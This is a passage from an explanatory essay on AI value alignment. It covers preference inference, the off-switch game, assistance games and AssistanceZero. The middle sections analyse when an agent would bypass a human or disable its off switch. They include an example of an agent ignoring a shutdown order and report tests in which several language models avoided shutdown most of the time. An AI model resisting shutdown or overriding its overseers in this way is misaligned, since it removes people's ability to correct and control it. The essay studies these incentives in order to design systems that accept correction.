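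Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the real ones. Like the other normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, this one doesn't come from the recorded choices. It is plausible for someone who regrets an evening of scrolling, but less plausible for someone whose reflective self considers every hour of rest a waste.

### Preferences formed under bad conditions

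Reflection helps less when injustice has shaped what a person wants on reflection. Suppose a girl grows up in a place where only boys go to school. If she wants to go but can't, an agent can avoid misreading her by working out what her options were. But she may have stopped wanting to go, and will sincerely say so if the agent asks. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued that preferences adapt in this way to what is available. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, warns that an AI guided by such preferences could act on data that "reflects entrenched discrimination".

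One repair is to ask what the girl would want if she knew more. That works if she has a false belief, for example that studying would make her ill. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that people's values can also change without them becoming better informed. The girl might come to love study if she goes to school, or home life if she stays at home. Each later self would approve of her own upbringing, so more information wouldn't decide between them.

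An agent that only has to satisfy a person's preferences could do so by changing them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if we measure success by whether preferences are satisfied, we can't tell whether an agent respected people's agency or shaped what they want. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell lists as open problems how to decide for someone whose preferences change and how to remove a machine's incentive to make people easier to satisfy.

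A record spanning centuries would reflect some people's preferences much more than others'. Writing from slave-owning societies, for example, reveals much more about what the owners wanted than about what enslaved people wanted. But a long record also shows how values change, which a record of a single moment can't. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, tried to use this historical information. They gathered 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and trained two language models for each of nine centuries to stand in for people of the time. They summarised each model's values in 19 numbers, based on its answers to moral dilemmas and questionnaires.

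An AI system then had to keep up with these values from century to century in one task and predict later ones in another. In a third task, the simulated people also learned from the AI, which could hold them back. Some methods retrained the AI on each new century's judgements, and others extended the trend from earlier centuries. Neither approach was clearly better. On the prediction task, extending the trend raised the best score from 23.3 to 29.5 with one training method and lowered it from 31.7 to 31.3 with another. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and say there are limits to how well the historical models reflect the real trends.

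The text is almost entirely in English, and about two thirds of it is legal documents. Laws and judgments record what people in power required, which may differ from what most people wanted. A deeper problem is that the scoring assumes later values are better. Qiu and colleagues wanted to avoid assuming which direction moral progress takes, so they measured progress by closeness to the values of later centuries. Nearly everyone now counts the abolition of slavery as progress, but not because it came later. If a century became crueller, an AI that anticipated the cruelty would score well.

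### When choices are not what matters

Sen also made a more basic objection to inferring preferences from choices. *Rational Fools* (1977) tells of two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first boy complains, but admits that he would have taken the small one himself. The second boy replies that the first has nothing to complain about, since he got the small apple.

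If choices reveal what is best for the chooser, the second boy is right. Sen explains that the first boy would have acted from *commitment*, following a principle even though it left him worse off. Sen contrasts this with *sympathy*, where another person's happiness makes one happier. A choice made from sympathy still shows what makes the chooser better off, but a choice made from commitment may not. An agent that learned only from the first boy's polite choices would keep giving him small apples, even if he would be better off with large ones.

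*Beyond Preferences* builds on this kind of criticism, arguing that people construct their preferences from reasons and from values such as honesty or beauty. A ranking leaves out the reasons, so it is a poor guide to new situations. An agent that knew why the boy took small apples would expect him to take the large one when he was alone. Some choices may not produce a ranking. Someone deciding whether to leave a democracy where they risk poverty for a secure life in a country without political freedom may think neither option is better, yet not be indifferent between them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which cites Sen's essay, also calls for "thick" models of value.

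*Beyond Preferences* proposes that each AI system follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road. A general assistant would admit when it doesn't know what its user wants, leave hard choices to the user, avoid manipulation and refuse to harm others. It would still learn the user's preferences, but would treat them as evidence about how to help.

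The paper argues that developers already do something like this, because they usually ask people whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than whether they personally enjoy it. The difference matters when the majority would gain at someone else's expense. For example, most users might enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but a standard could give the copyright holders a veto. The paper also predicts that people who disagree about nearly everything will find it easier to agree on some limits than on how to weigh everyone's preferences.

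### Russell's reply

In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels reports an exchange with Russell. Gardels had argued that there is no universal set of values for AI to follow. Russell replied that he knew of nobody working on alignment who plans to install one. A machine could instead learn a separate model of each person's preferences, billions in all, and maximise the sum of their utilities. An action that affected only one community would then reflect that community's values. Where communities conflict, any decision-maker would have to make trade-offs.

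Russell's definition of preferences also answers part of Sen's objection. Because it covers complete futures, the first boy can prefer a future in which he politely takes the small apple to one in which his friend grabs the large one, so his complaint makes sense. But when preferences can be about more things, more of them fit any given choice. To know which apple to give the boy tomorrow, Russell's agent needs the boy's reasons, which *Beyond Preferences* says a ranking leaves out.

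Adding up utilities is harder to defend. The usual argument for it is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, summarised in *Beyond Preferences*. If the AI and every person obey the standard axioms of rational choice, and the AI follows any preference that everyone shares, then it must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. Neither the theorem nor people's choices supply the weights. Suppose Ann opens the office window on 88% of days when it is up to her, and Bob closes it on 73% of his. With β = 1 for both, Ann's preference has strength 2 and Bob's has strength 1, so the agent opens the window. But if Ann is careful, with β = 2, and Bob is careless, with β = 0.5, the strengths are 1 and 2, and the agent should close it. An agent that uses one β for everybody gives extra weight to people who choose consistently.

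A plain sum also counts malicious preferences. Russell told Gardels that a person's right to life outweighs someone else's religious belief that they should be killed. But a sum doesn't include rights, so if enough people held that belief, their preferences could outweigh the person's preference to live. Russell's open problems include how to handle the preferences of evil people and how to compare different people's preferences. Commenters on *Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?*, a review of Russell's book, add that the first principle counts only human preferences. Animals would then matter only as far as people care about them.

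Standards based on roles have some of the same problems, since a slave-owning society also had standards for a good servant. *Beyond Preferences* acknowledges that many norms are oppressive, and therefore proposes using norms that people would accept under fair conditions. Few real negotiations include everyone affected, so the paper allows for hypothetical agreements. Predicting those agreements requires knowing what the people want. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), which develops this idea further, assumes that the aim of agreement is mutual benefit and measures it by people's preferences or welfare.

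Both approaches therefore need to infer preferences, but they can use the results differently. Russell's agent would estimate which country the would-be emigrant prefers, and if it became confident enough, it would have a reason to steer them there. The assistant in *Beyond Preferences* would explain what life is like in each country and let the person decide, even if it could predict their choice.

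## Why uncertainty gives an agent a reason to accept being switched off

An agent built on Russell's three principles has one aim, to realise human preferences, so it will leave a decision to the human, or let the human switch it off, only if it expects the human to be better off as a result. The assistant in *Beyond Preferences*, by contrast, leaves hard choices to people because its role requires it.

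An agent that is sure of its objective usually has a reason to avoid being switched off. A robot sent to fetch coffee can't deliver it once it is off, so it could resist an off switch even without a survival instinct. In 1951 Alan Turing imagined people keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", which works only if the machines leave the power switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what an agent would have to believe to leave the switch alone willingly.

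### Doubt that nothing can settle

Suppose an agent is considering an action that it thinks is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and doing nothing is worth 0. If these are its only options, the agent acts, just as it would if it were certain the action was worth 1.

Russell points out that an agent's doubt about the reward makes no difference if no further evidence can arrive, since only the average reward then matters. An agent with serious doubts about what people want can therefore have as strong an incentive to keep running as an agent with no doubts.

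If the agent could first find out whether the action was worth +10 or −20, it would act only in the good case, for an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7. The average reward is still 1, but it no longer determines the best plan, because the agent's choice can depend on which candidate is true. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell treats the flow of information from people to a running machine as the main difference between the standard model and the new one.

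In general, if U is the value of the action to the human,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of choosing after learning U, and the right side is the value of choosing before. The difference is the *value of information*, here 7 − 1 = 6. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. The result requires that the decision-maker maximises expected value and is certain to update by Bayes' rule, and that learning doesn't change the available options or the preferences.

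In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) doubts that every agent will meet these conditions. Exact Bayesian updating is too slow for large problems, and an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may refuse free information because it could be misleading. The cautious robot in inverse reward design plans for the worst case, so Good's guarantee doesn't automatically apply to it.

### The off-switch game

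A human who can stop the agent can supply the missing information. In the off-switch game, the human knows U but can't write it down, and the agent has only a probability distribution over it. The agent moves first and has three options:

- *Act.* The agent bypasses the human, perhaps by disabling the off switch, and the human gets U.
- *Switch itself off.* The human gets 0.
- *Wait.* The agent announces the action and lets the human decide. The human gets U if they allow it and 0 if they switch the agent off.

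A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The expected benefit, G, is the probability that the action is good times its average value when it is good. The expected harm, L, is calculated the same way for the bad cases. Acting is worth G − L, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth G.

Waiting beats acting by L, because the human prevents all the harm. It beats switching off by G, because the human lets through all the benefit. The gain over the better alternative is therefore

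gain from waiting = min(G, L)

In the example, G is 7 and L is 6, so the agent gains 6 by waiting. Neither G nor L can be negative, so the agent never has a reason to bypass a rational human. If it assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, waiting is strictly better than both alternatives. This is the main theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, and it holds however confident the agent is. If the chance of harm were one in a million, waiting would still gain the agent 0.00002.

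Under the theorem, the agent also has a reason not to switch itself off. A simpler way to make an agent accept shutdown would be to reward it for being off, but then it would have a reason to get itself switched off. Soares and colleagues, who posed the shutdown problem in 2015, tried to adjust a known utility function so that the agent would allow shutdown and otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result of this approach was an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

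The theorem assumes that the human knows what the action is worth and that the human's decision is the only further evidence the agent will receive. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent may avoid shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational, if each has information the other lacks.

### People and lightning

The agent must also believe that the human's decision depends on the value of the action. Suppose it believes the human presses the switch at random 30% of the time, whatever the action is worth. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, less than the 1 it gets by acting.

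The rational human in the example also presses the switch 30% of the time, yet waiting for that human is worth 7, because they press it in exactly the cases where the action would do harm. An agent could predict perfectly how often shutdowns happen and still have no reason to allow them if it knew nothing about why they happen.

The same holds for any frequency. If a random event stops the agent with probability q, waiting is worth (1 − q) times the average reward. That value lies between 0, the value of switching off, and the average reward, the value of acting, so waiting can't beat the better of the two. A noisily rational human with β = 0 chooses at random, so the same result applies. The agent has a reason to wait only if its choice model connects the human's decisions to what the human wants.

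### A shutdown as evidence

With such a model, the agent can change its mind about an action when the human tries to switch it off. Suppose a good action is worth 10 and a harmful one −20, the chance of harm is 1%, and the human makes the wrong decision 1% of the time. In 10,000 cases, 100 of the actions would be harmful and the human would stop 99 of them. The human would also stop 99 of the 9,900 good ones by mistake, so half of all shutdowns would be justified. Before the human tries to switch the agent off, the action is worth 9.7 on average. Afterwards it is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so the agent prefers to be off.

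Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, uses this kind of reasoning against an argument by Elliott Thornley. Thornley proved in 2024 that, under several assumptions about rational preference, an agent that expects better results if nobody presses its shutdown button will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Thorstad replies that this result describes what the agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A request to stop, especially an urgent one, is a credible sign that carrying on could be disastrous, so an agent that cares about human preferences may then prefer to stop.

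The reply works only if the agent waits for a request to switch off and trusts it. An agent that expects most such requests to be mistakes has a reason to disable the off switch in advance.

Thorstad also reviews shutdown tests on language models. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting when the instructions told them how to comply, and also when the instructions told them they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them.

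The effect of giving a reason fits the idea that a shutdown is easier to accept when it carries information about what people want. But clearer instructions could explain the effect just as well, and nobody designed these models to compute a posterior over human preferences, so the tests are weak evidence about the off-switch game.

### Listening is not deferring

Good's theorem covers an agent that hears the human's verdict and then makes its own choice, whereas an agent that waits in the off-switch game has to accept the verdict. Neth points out that these two arrangements can lead to different outcomes when the human makes mistakes.

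Suppose the chance of harm is still 1% but the human is wrong 5% of the time. After a shutdown order, the probability of harm rises only to about 16%, and the action is still worth about +5.2, so the agent would ignore the order if it could. Listening first would therefore be worth 9.7, the same as acting at once, because the order wouldn't change what the agent does. Accepting the human's decision is worth only 9.4, so the agent bypasses the human.

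The value of information therefore gives an agent a reason to listen to people, but it gives the agent a reason to obey them only if they are right often enough for their instructions to change its decision.

### How many mistakes the agent will accept

If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, they lose that share of the benefit and suffer that share of the harm:

waiting = G(1 − e) − Le

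The table applies this to an action that is worth +10 if it is good and −20 if it is bad.

| Chance of harm | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Waiting is best until e reaches | After that, the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | 5 − 15e | 33% | Switches itself off |
| 30% | 1 | 7 − 13e | 46% | Acts |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% | Acts |

The limit on e is min(G, L)/(G + L). It is highest, at one half, when the expected benefit and harm are equal. The agent will then wait for anyone who does better than a coin toss. As it becomes more confident that the action is beneficial or harmful, the human must be more accurate for it to wait. An agent with no doubt will wait only for a human who never makes a mistake, and even then it gains nothing by waiting.

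An agent is sometimes right to refuse to be switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has fairly good information about what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. But an agent that was wrongly confident would do the same calculation and could refuse to let a competent adult switch it off.

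An agent can also overestimate how many mistakes people make. The would-be emigrant who thought that neither country was better might pick a different one each time they had to choose on a form. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon prove that a person forced to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to the agent. The agent would then have less reason to defer to this person, even though they had made no mistake. The paper proposes letting people say that they can't rank the options.

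### Five numbers that settle the choice

People may be better at spotting bad actions than at recognising good ones, or the reverse, so a single error rate is often too simple. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow the agent to have any belief about U and the human to make any pattern of mistakes. They show that the agent's best choice depends on only five numbers:

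- the probability that the action is good
- its average value if it is good
- its average value if it is bad
- the probability that the human decides correctly if it is good
- the probability that the human decides correctly if it is bad

The first three numbers determine G and L, and the value of waiting is

G × (share of good actions allowed) − L × (share of bad actions allowed)

The theorem as printed has the wrong probability in its last term, but the proof has the right one.

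Waiting therefore beats acting whenever L times the share of bad actions stopped is larger than G times the share of good actions stopped. When the chance of harm is 1%, L is 0.2 and G is 9.9, so stopping a given share of good actions lowers the expected value about fifty times as much as missing the same share of bad ones. If the human never stops a good action but misses half of the bad ones, waiting is worth 9.8, compared with 9.7 for acting, and the agent waits. If the human catches every bad action but also stops 3% of the good ones, waiting is worth only 9.6, and the agent bypasses the human even though this human prevents more harm than the first.

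At the other extreme, a human who approves everything gives the agent no reason to disable the switch, because they will never use it. *Human Control* (2023) distinguishes obedience, meaning that the agent shuts down when asked, from vigilance, meaning that the human asks whenever letting the agent proceed has a negative expected value. A reason to wait can make an agent obedient, but it can't ensure that the human asks for a shutdown when they should.

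The five numbers also make it easy to handle beliefs that aren't bell curves. Neth adapts an example of Russell's in which an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. It has a 90% chance of being good, with an average value of 45 if so, and a 10% chance of being bad, with an average value of −5. G is therefore 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, and L is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and waiting for a reliable answer is worth 40.5, so Rob should stop asking if Alice's answers are misleading more than about 1.2% of the time.

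Standard game theory assumes rational players, so to use it, Wängberg and colleagues treat a human who is wrong 10% of the time as a rational human who has a 10% chance of wanting the opposite. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that people don't try to minimise their own utility. But with only two options, the wrong choice is also the worst one, so this objection doesn't affect the numbers. Their more serious objection is that the agent in this model starts with a belief about U but never learns about U from anything the human has done.

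### Starting from recorded choices

Benavoli and colleagues therefore add an earlier step, in which the agent estimates the human's utilities from a set of the human's past choices. It then plays the off-switch game with the resulting posterior. They prove that if the human is rational, the agent never has a reason to disable its switch. If the human makes random errors, the agent will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utilities, though uncertainty alone may not be enough.

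In another set of 1,000 simulations, the agent saw 30 noisy comparisons. One version of the agent kept only its single best estimate of the utilities, as an ordinary neural network would, and it never deferred. Three other versions approximated the full posterior in different ways. All three sometimes deferred and made similar decisions, so even a rough measure of uncertainty was much better than none.

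The simulations could only confirm the theorem, since an agent with no doubt can't gain anything from a human who makes mistakes. But the result matters in practice because many systems learn a single number for the value of each option. Such a system would have no reason to wait if it maximised expected value, even if its estimates came from very little data.

Benavoli and colleagues also consider a penalty for communicating with the human. Under this penalty, an agent with no uncertainty will never defer, even to a rational human, because it would be penalised for seeking an answer it already expects. They conclude that people who want to keep the off switch should avoid penalising the agent for sending messages.

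### The formula for a bell-shaped belief

Suppose the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with average μ and standard deviation σ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that

gain from waiting = σ² × S − |μ| × C

S is the sensitivity of the human's decision to the action's value, measured as the average rise in the probability that the human allows the action per unit increase in its value. C is the probability of a correction, in which the human overrules what the agent would have done alone. If μ is positive, the agent would have acted, so a correction is a shutdown. If μ is negative, the agent would have switched itself off, so a correction is permission to act.

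The product |μ| × C would be the agent's average loss if the corrections were to happen at random. For example, an agent that expects to gain 1 from an action loses 1, on average, each time a random event stops it.

The product σ² × S is the agent's benefit from the human's corrections not being random. It equals the covariance between the action's value and the human's permission, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. It is zero if the agent is certain of the action's value or if the human's decision doesn't depend on it. If the human stops better actions more often than worse ones, S is negative and the agent should never wait.

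The formula works for any belief if the covariance replaces σ² × S. In the first example, with a 30% chance of harm and a rational human, the covariance is 6.3 and random corrections would lose 1 × 0.3 = 0.3, so the gain is again 6.3 − 0.3 = 6.

In the next table, μ is 1 and the human misjudges the action's value by a random amount with the standard deviation shown.

| Agent's doubt, σ | Size of the human's errors | σ² × S | \|μ\| × C | Gain from waiting |
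|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.13 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.33 | −0.17 |

The very uncertain agent waits even for the error-prone human. The more confident agent waits for the accurate human but bypasses the error-prone one, although both agents expect the same average value from the action. If μ were 0, corrections would lose no value on average, and the agent would wait for anyone whose decisions were even slightly better than random.

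For a noisily rational human, S equals β times the average of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the human allows the action. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define β the other way round, so that a higher value means a less reliable human.) The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half and close to zero when the agent can predict the human's decision. A human who almost always switches the agent off, whatever it proposes, therefore gives the agent little reason to wait.

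### The price of extra doubt

Making an agent more uncertain than the evidence supports makes it easier to switch off but less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a designer who knows roughly what customers want and builds an agent that will get a noisy clue from each of them. The designer can make the agent treat the clue as noisier than it is, which increases its uncertainty and strengthens its incentive to wait. In their simulations, customers did best when the agent's uncertainty matched the posterior that Bayes' rule gives for the true amount of noise.

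The earlier numbers show where the loss comes from. Suppose the true chance of harm is 1% and the human is wrong 5% of the time. An accurate agent acts, which is worth 9.7. An agent built to believe the chance of harm is 30% waits, which is worth 9.4, so the human's mistakes lose them 0.3 on average. If the true chance of harm is 30% instead, an accurate agent waits, which is worth 6.35, while an agent that believes the chance is 1% acts, which is worth only 1.

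In this example, the loss from too much confidence is about 18 times the loss from too much doubt. A designer who can't tell the two situations apart should therefore prefer the doubtful agent, unless the safe situation is more than about 18 times as common. The calculation leaves out the time people spend answering, which would count against the doubtful agent.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that giving an agent the same incentive to wait reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. One possible reason is that the best of many options usually looks good, which makes |μ| large in the formula, so it takes more added doubt to make waiting worthwhile. An agent with extreme doubt also can't tell which option to propose. If Rob ignored everything it knew about Alice's tastes, it would always ask before booking, but she would have to reject one unsuitable hotel after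 another.

Other ways of making agents accept shutdown also have drawbacks. Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, which removes one motive for resisting shutdown. Thorstad objects that such an agent will choose at random between stopping early and continuing, even when continuing would let it do far more good.

Benavoli and colleagues propose giving a shutdown instruction strict priority over every other task, so that no benefit could justify evading it. This agent would stop when asked, however confident it was and however often the human made mistakes, even if the human were a toddler.

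## When an uncertain agent should ask, and what it should ask

In the off-switch game, the agent can ask only whether to go ahead with an action it has already chosen. Rob, the assistant booking a hotel, could first ask Alice what kind she likes, so that she doesn't have to reject one hotel after another. To decide whether a question is worth her time, Rob has to work out what it would do after each possible answer.

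### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this situation as an assistance game. A human and an agent act in the same world and see each other's actions. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a number (or list of numbers) θ that represents what the human wants. The agent starts with only a prior over θ. The human knows both θ and that prior.

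This assistance game differs from ordinary IRL in two ways. First, the agent wants the human to have coffee, whereas an IRL agent that watched people in the morning and adopted their reward function would want coffee for itself. Second, IRL assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them. In the assistance game, someone who knows that the agent is learning has a reason to show it where the spare coffee is, and the agent has a reason to ask what the steam button does. Nobody needs to program teaching or asking as separate goals, because both raise the shared reward.

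In an example from the paper, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The agent then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, and θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. If they ignored the agent, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. The agent would infer that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, their own items are worth 1, but the agent makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 from the agent's. When both players use their best strategies, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

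Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid before the robot took over. When the person steered as efficiently as possible, they went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the other areas. The robot earned more reward after taking over if the person had considered what it would learn and visited several good areas.

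The human can even teach by doing nothing. In a simulated kitchen in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the human sometimes waits instead of picking an ingredient, because any ingredient might suggest the wrong recipe. A robot that assumed the human was cooking alone would have to treat the pause as a mistake. So people who try to teach an agent can mislead it if its model of their choices doesn't allow for teaching.

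### What a question is worth

A question is worth asking if the value of the information in the answer exceeds the cost of asking:

E[max E(reward | answer)] − max E(reward) > cost

Each "max" picks the agent's best action, and the outer average is over the answers the human might give. The cost has to be in the same units as the reward.

If the agent in the paperclip game has to act without seeing the human make anything, its best choice is to make 50 of each item, for a reward of 50. If it asks which item the human prefers and gets a truthful answer, it can make 90 of that item. Each preferred item is worth 0.75 on average, so the expected reward rises to 67.5, and the agent should ask if doing so reduces the reward by less than 17.5. If the human answers wrongly at random at least 39% of the time, asking doesn't help, because the agent would do best to make 50 of each whatever the answer.

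Once the human has said "paperclips", knowing θ exactly would raise the expected reward only to 67.8. All further questions together would be worth less than 0.3.

| Question | Information gained | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Do you prefer paperclips or staples? | 1 bit | 17.5 |
| If paperclips: is θ above 3/4? | 1 bit | 0 |
| If paperclips: is θ above 5/9? | 0.5 bits | 0.28 |

The question about 3/4 halves the range of possible values, but the agent would make 90 paperclips after either answer. The question about 5/9 gives half as much information, but its answer makes the agent switch to 50 of each one time in nine. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same idea to choose questions. In its example, a robot has narrowed its options to two plans that both collect a cherry and leave a pear, so it needs to ask only about an apple and some corn.

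How much a question burdens the user also depends on when the agent asks it. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, imagines a personal assistant that notices a critical warning at work, messages about a school event and a health alert within a short time. The assistant should raise the warning at once, but the health alert can wait for a pause and the messages for a later summary. Ferreira offers a framework for such decisions but no measurements of how much interruptions burden people.

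### Questions for a designer

A designer can't easily say what a reward function leaves out, so in *Active Inverse Reward Design* the agent offers a few candidate reward functions and asks which would produce the best behaviour in the training environment. The agent then updates its beliefs with the IRD formula, treating the designer's answer as a proxy chosen from a short list.

Suppose Alice is designing an assistant that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. In training, her favourite flight is a $7 nonstop. She writes a reward function that penalises price and stopovers but forgets about overnight flights. The assistant picks the $7 flight, so she considers the job finished. IRD can infer from her reward function that this flight is the best of the training flights, but not how she would rank the others.

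The assistant therefore offers her two reward functions that ignore stopovers. One would pick a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither, but she prefers the $8 one, so the assistant learns that she minds flying overnight. Comparing inferior options can reveal much more than just identifying the best option. With five options, there are only five possible answers to "Which is best?", but 120 possible rankings.

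The agent chooses the question with the largest expected information gain:

information gain = agent's uncertainty about the answer − designer's expected uncertainty about the answer

If Alice would answer by tossing a coin, neither she nor the agent can predict her answer. Both terms are 1 bit, so the agent gains nothing by asking. The best questions are easy for Alice to answer but have answers that the agent finds hard to predict.

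The researchers tested the method with a simulated designer that answered 20 questions. One task was to choose among 100 flights with 20 features each, and the other was to navigate a grid towards hot objects and away from cold ones. In new environments, agents that chose their questions this way lost much less reward than agents that asked random questions or used ordinary IRD. Even random short lists beat ordinary IRD after as few as five questions.

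In another version, the agent asked about one feature at a time, and the designer set that feature's weight while the others stayed fixed. This worked well even when the true reward depended on combinations of features. But an agent that wrongly assumed the reward was a simple weighted sum became confident and performed badly, much like the agent that misread the cake eater.

These tests favoured the method because the agent knew exactly how reliable the simulated designer was. The agent also maximises information rather than the value of its decisions, so it might ask about 3/4 in the paperclip game. And as with ordinary IRD, it can't learn anything about lava if the training map has none. He and Dragan's method is better suited to that problem because it proposes new environments to the designer.

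*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes another rule, which is to ask the question that guarantees the largest reduction in error, whatever the answer. In a small simulation in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2023), an agent that chose its questions needed about 70 to find a nearly optimal policy, while one that learned passively needed about 200.

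### Learning and acting together

An agent could ask all its questions before acting. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes an early plan for AI alignment that separated learning from acting in this way. The plan was to run IRL on a large database of human behaviour, such as the internet, and then train an AI to maximise the resulting reward function.

Rohin Shah, first author of the 2020 paper *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, explained its case against this separation on the podcast TalkRL. Suppose a robot has to bake Alice a pie while she is at the office and can't be reached. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. The robot can make the crust, ask about the filling when she gets home, and then finish the pie. A system that must settle on a reward function before it acts has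 to either guess the filling or wait until she gets home to make the crust.

Combining learning with acting also helps the robot avoid pointless questions. A system that only learns Alice's reward function might ask where she would hide if Martians landed, since the answer is part of what she wants. A robot that also plans its actions can predict that the answer won't affect anything it does, and wait to ask until there are signs of Martians.

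The robot can also learn while it helps. It can start by loading the dishwasher, which Alice almost certainly wants, and fetch a mixing bowl when it sees her collecting ingredients. A system that learns first and helps later would have to watch her bake a whole pie before it could help with the next one.

Shah's argument applies to agents that calculate perfectly and doesn't explain how to build one. Such an agent has to keep a probability for every reward function Alice might have and plan for everything it might learn later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the players' problem can be rewritten as a decision problem for a single planner who can't see θ. This makes it much easier than most cooperative games with hidden information, but still far too hard to solve exactly when θ has many possible values.

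### Building a house in Minecraft

Earlier work on assistance games mostly used small grids with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game with more than 10^400 possible goals, set in a version of Minecraft. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. Both players can move, place blocks and break them. They gain 1 point for each correct change and lose 1 for each wrong one.

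An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and lost it points. With extra tuning, the assistant still built only about 7% of the house. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might then gain by stopping the person from building.

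The AssistanceZero algorithm separates prediction from planning. A neural network uses the game so far to predict which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, then simulates many sequences of moves and picks an action that does well on average under those predictions.

The table shows results with a simulated person.

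| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts what the person will do and does it | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained to imitate an expert human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The researchers also had to choose a model of the person, so they recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared eight models with the recordings. In the first three minutes, the real people completed 25% of a house. Models that built almost optimally, including one that approximated noisy rationality, completed about 80%. The model used for the table, which combines imitation of the recorded people with planning, completed 26%.

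In a study with real players, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in random order. They rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert human's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

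The assistant could not ask questions, so these results are evidence for learning while helping rather than for asking. The players also knew exactly what they wanted because they had a blueprint, whereas someone designing their own house might change their mind while building it.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way, with chat messages as the moves. One model would play a person with a task that the assistant can't see, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant could then earn a reward by asking a clarifying question that leads to a better result several messages later. But the judge's score would be another proxy reward, and the simulated person would be another choice model that could be wrong.

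### Guarantees that depend on the human

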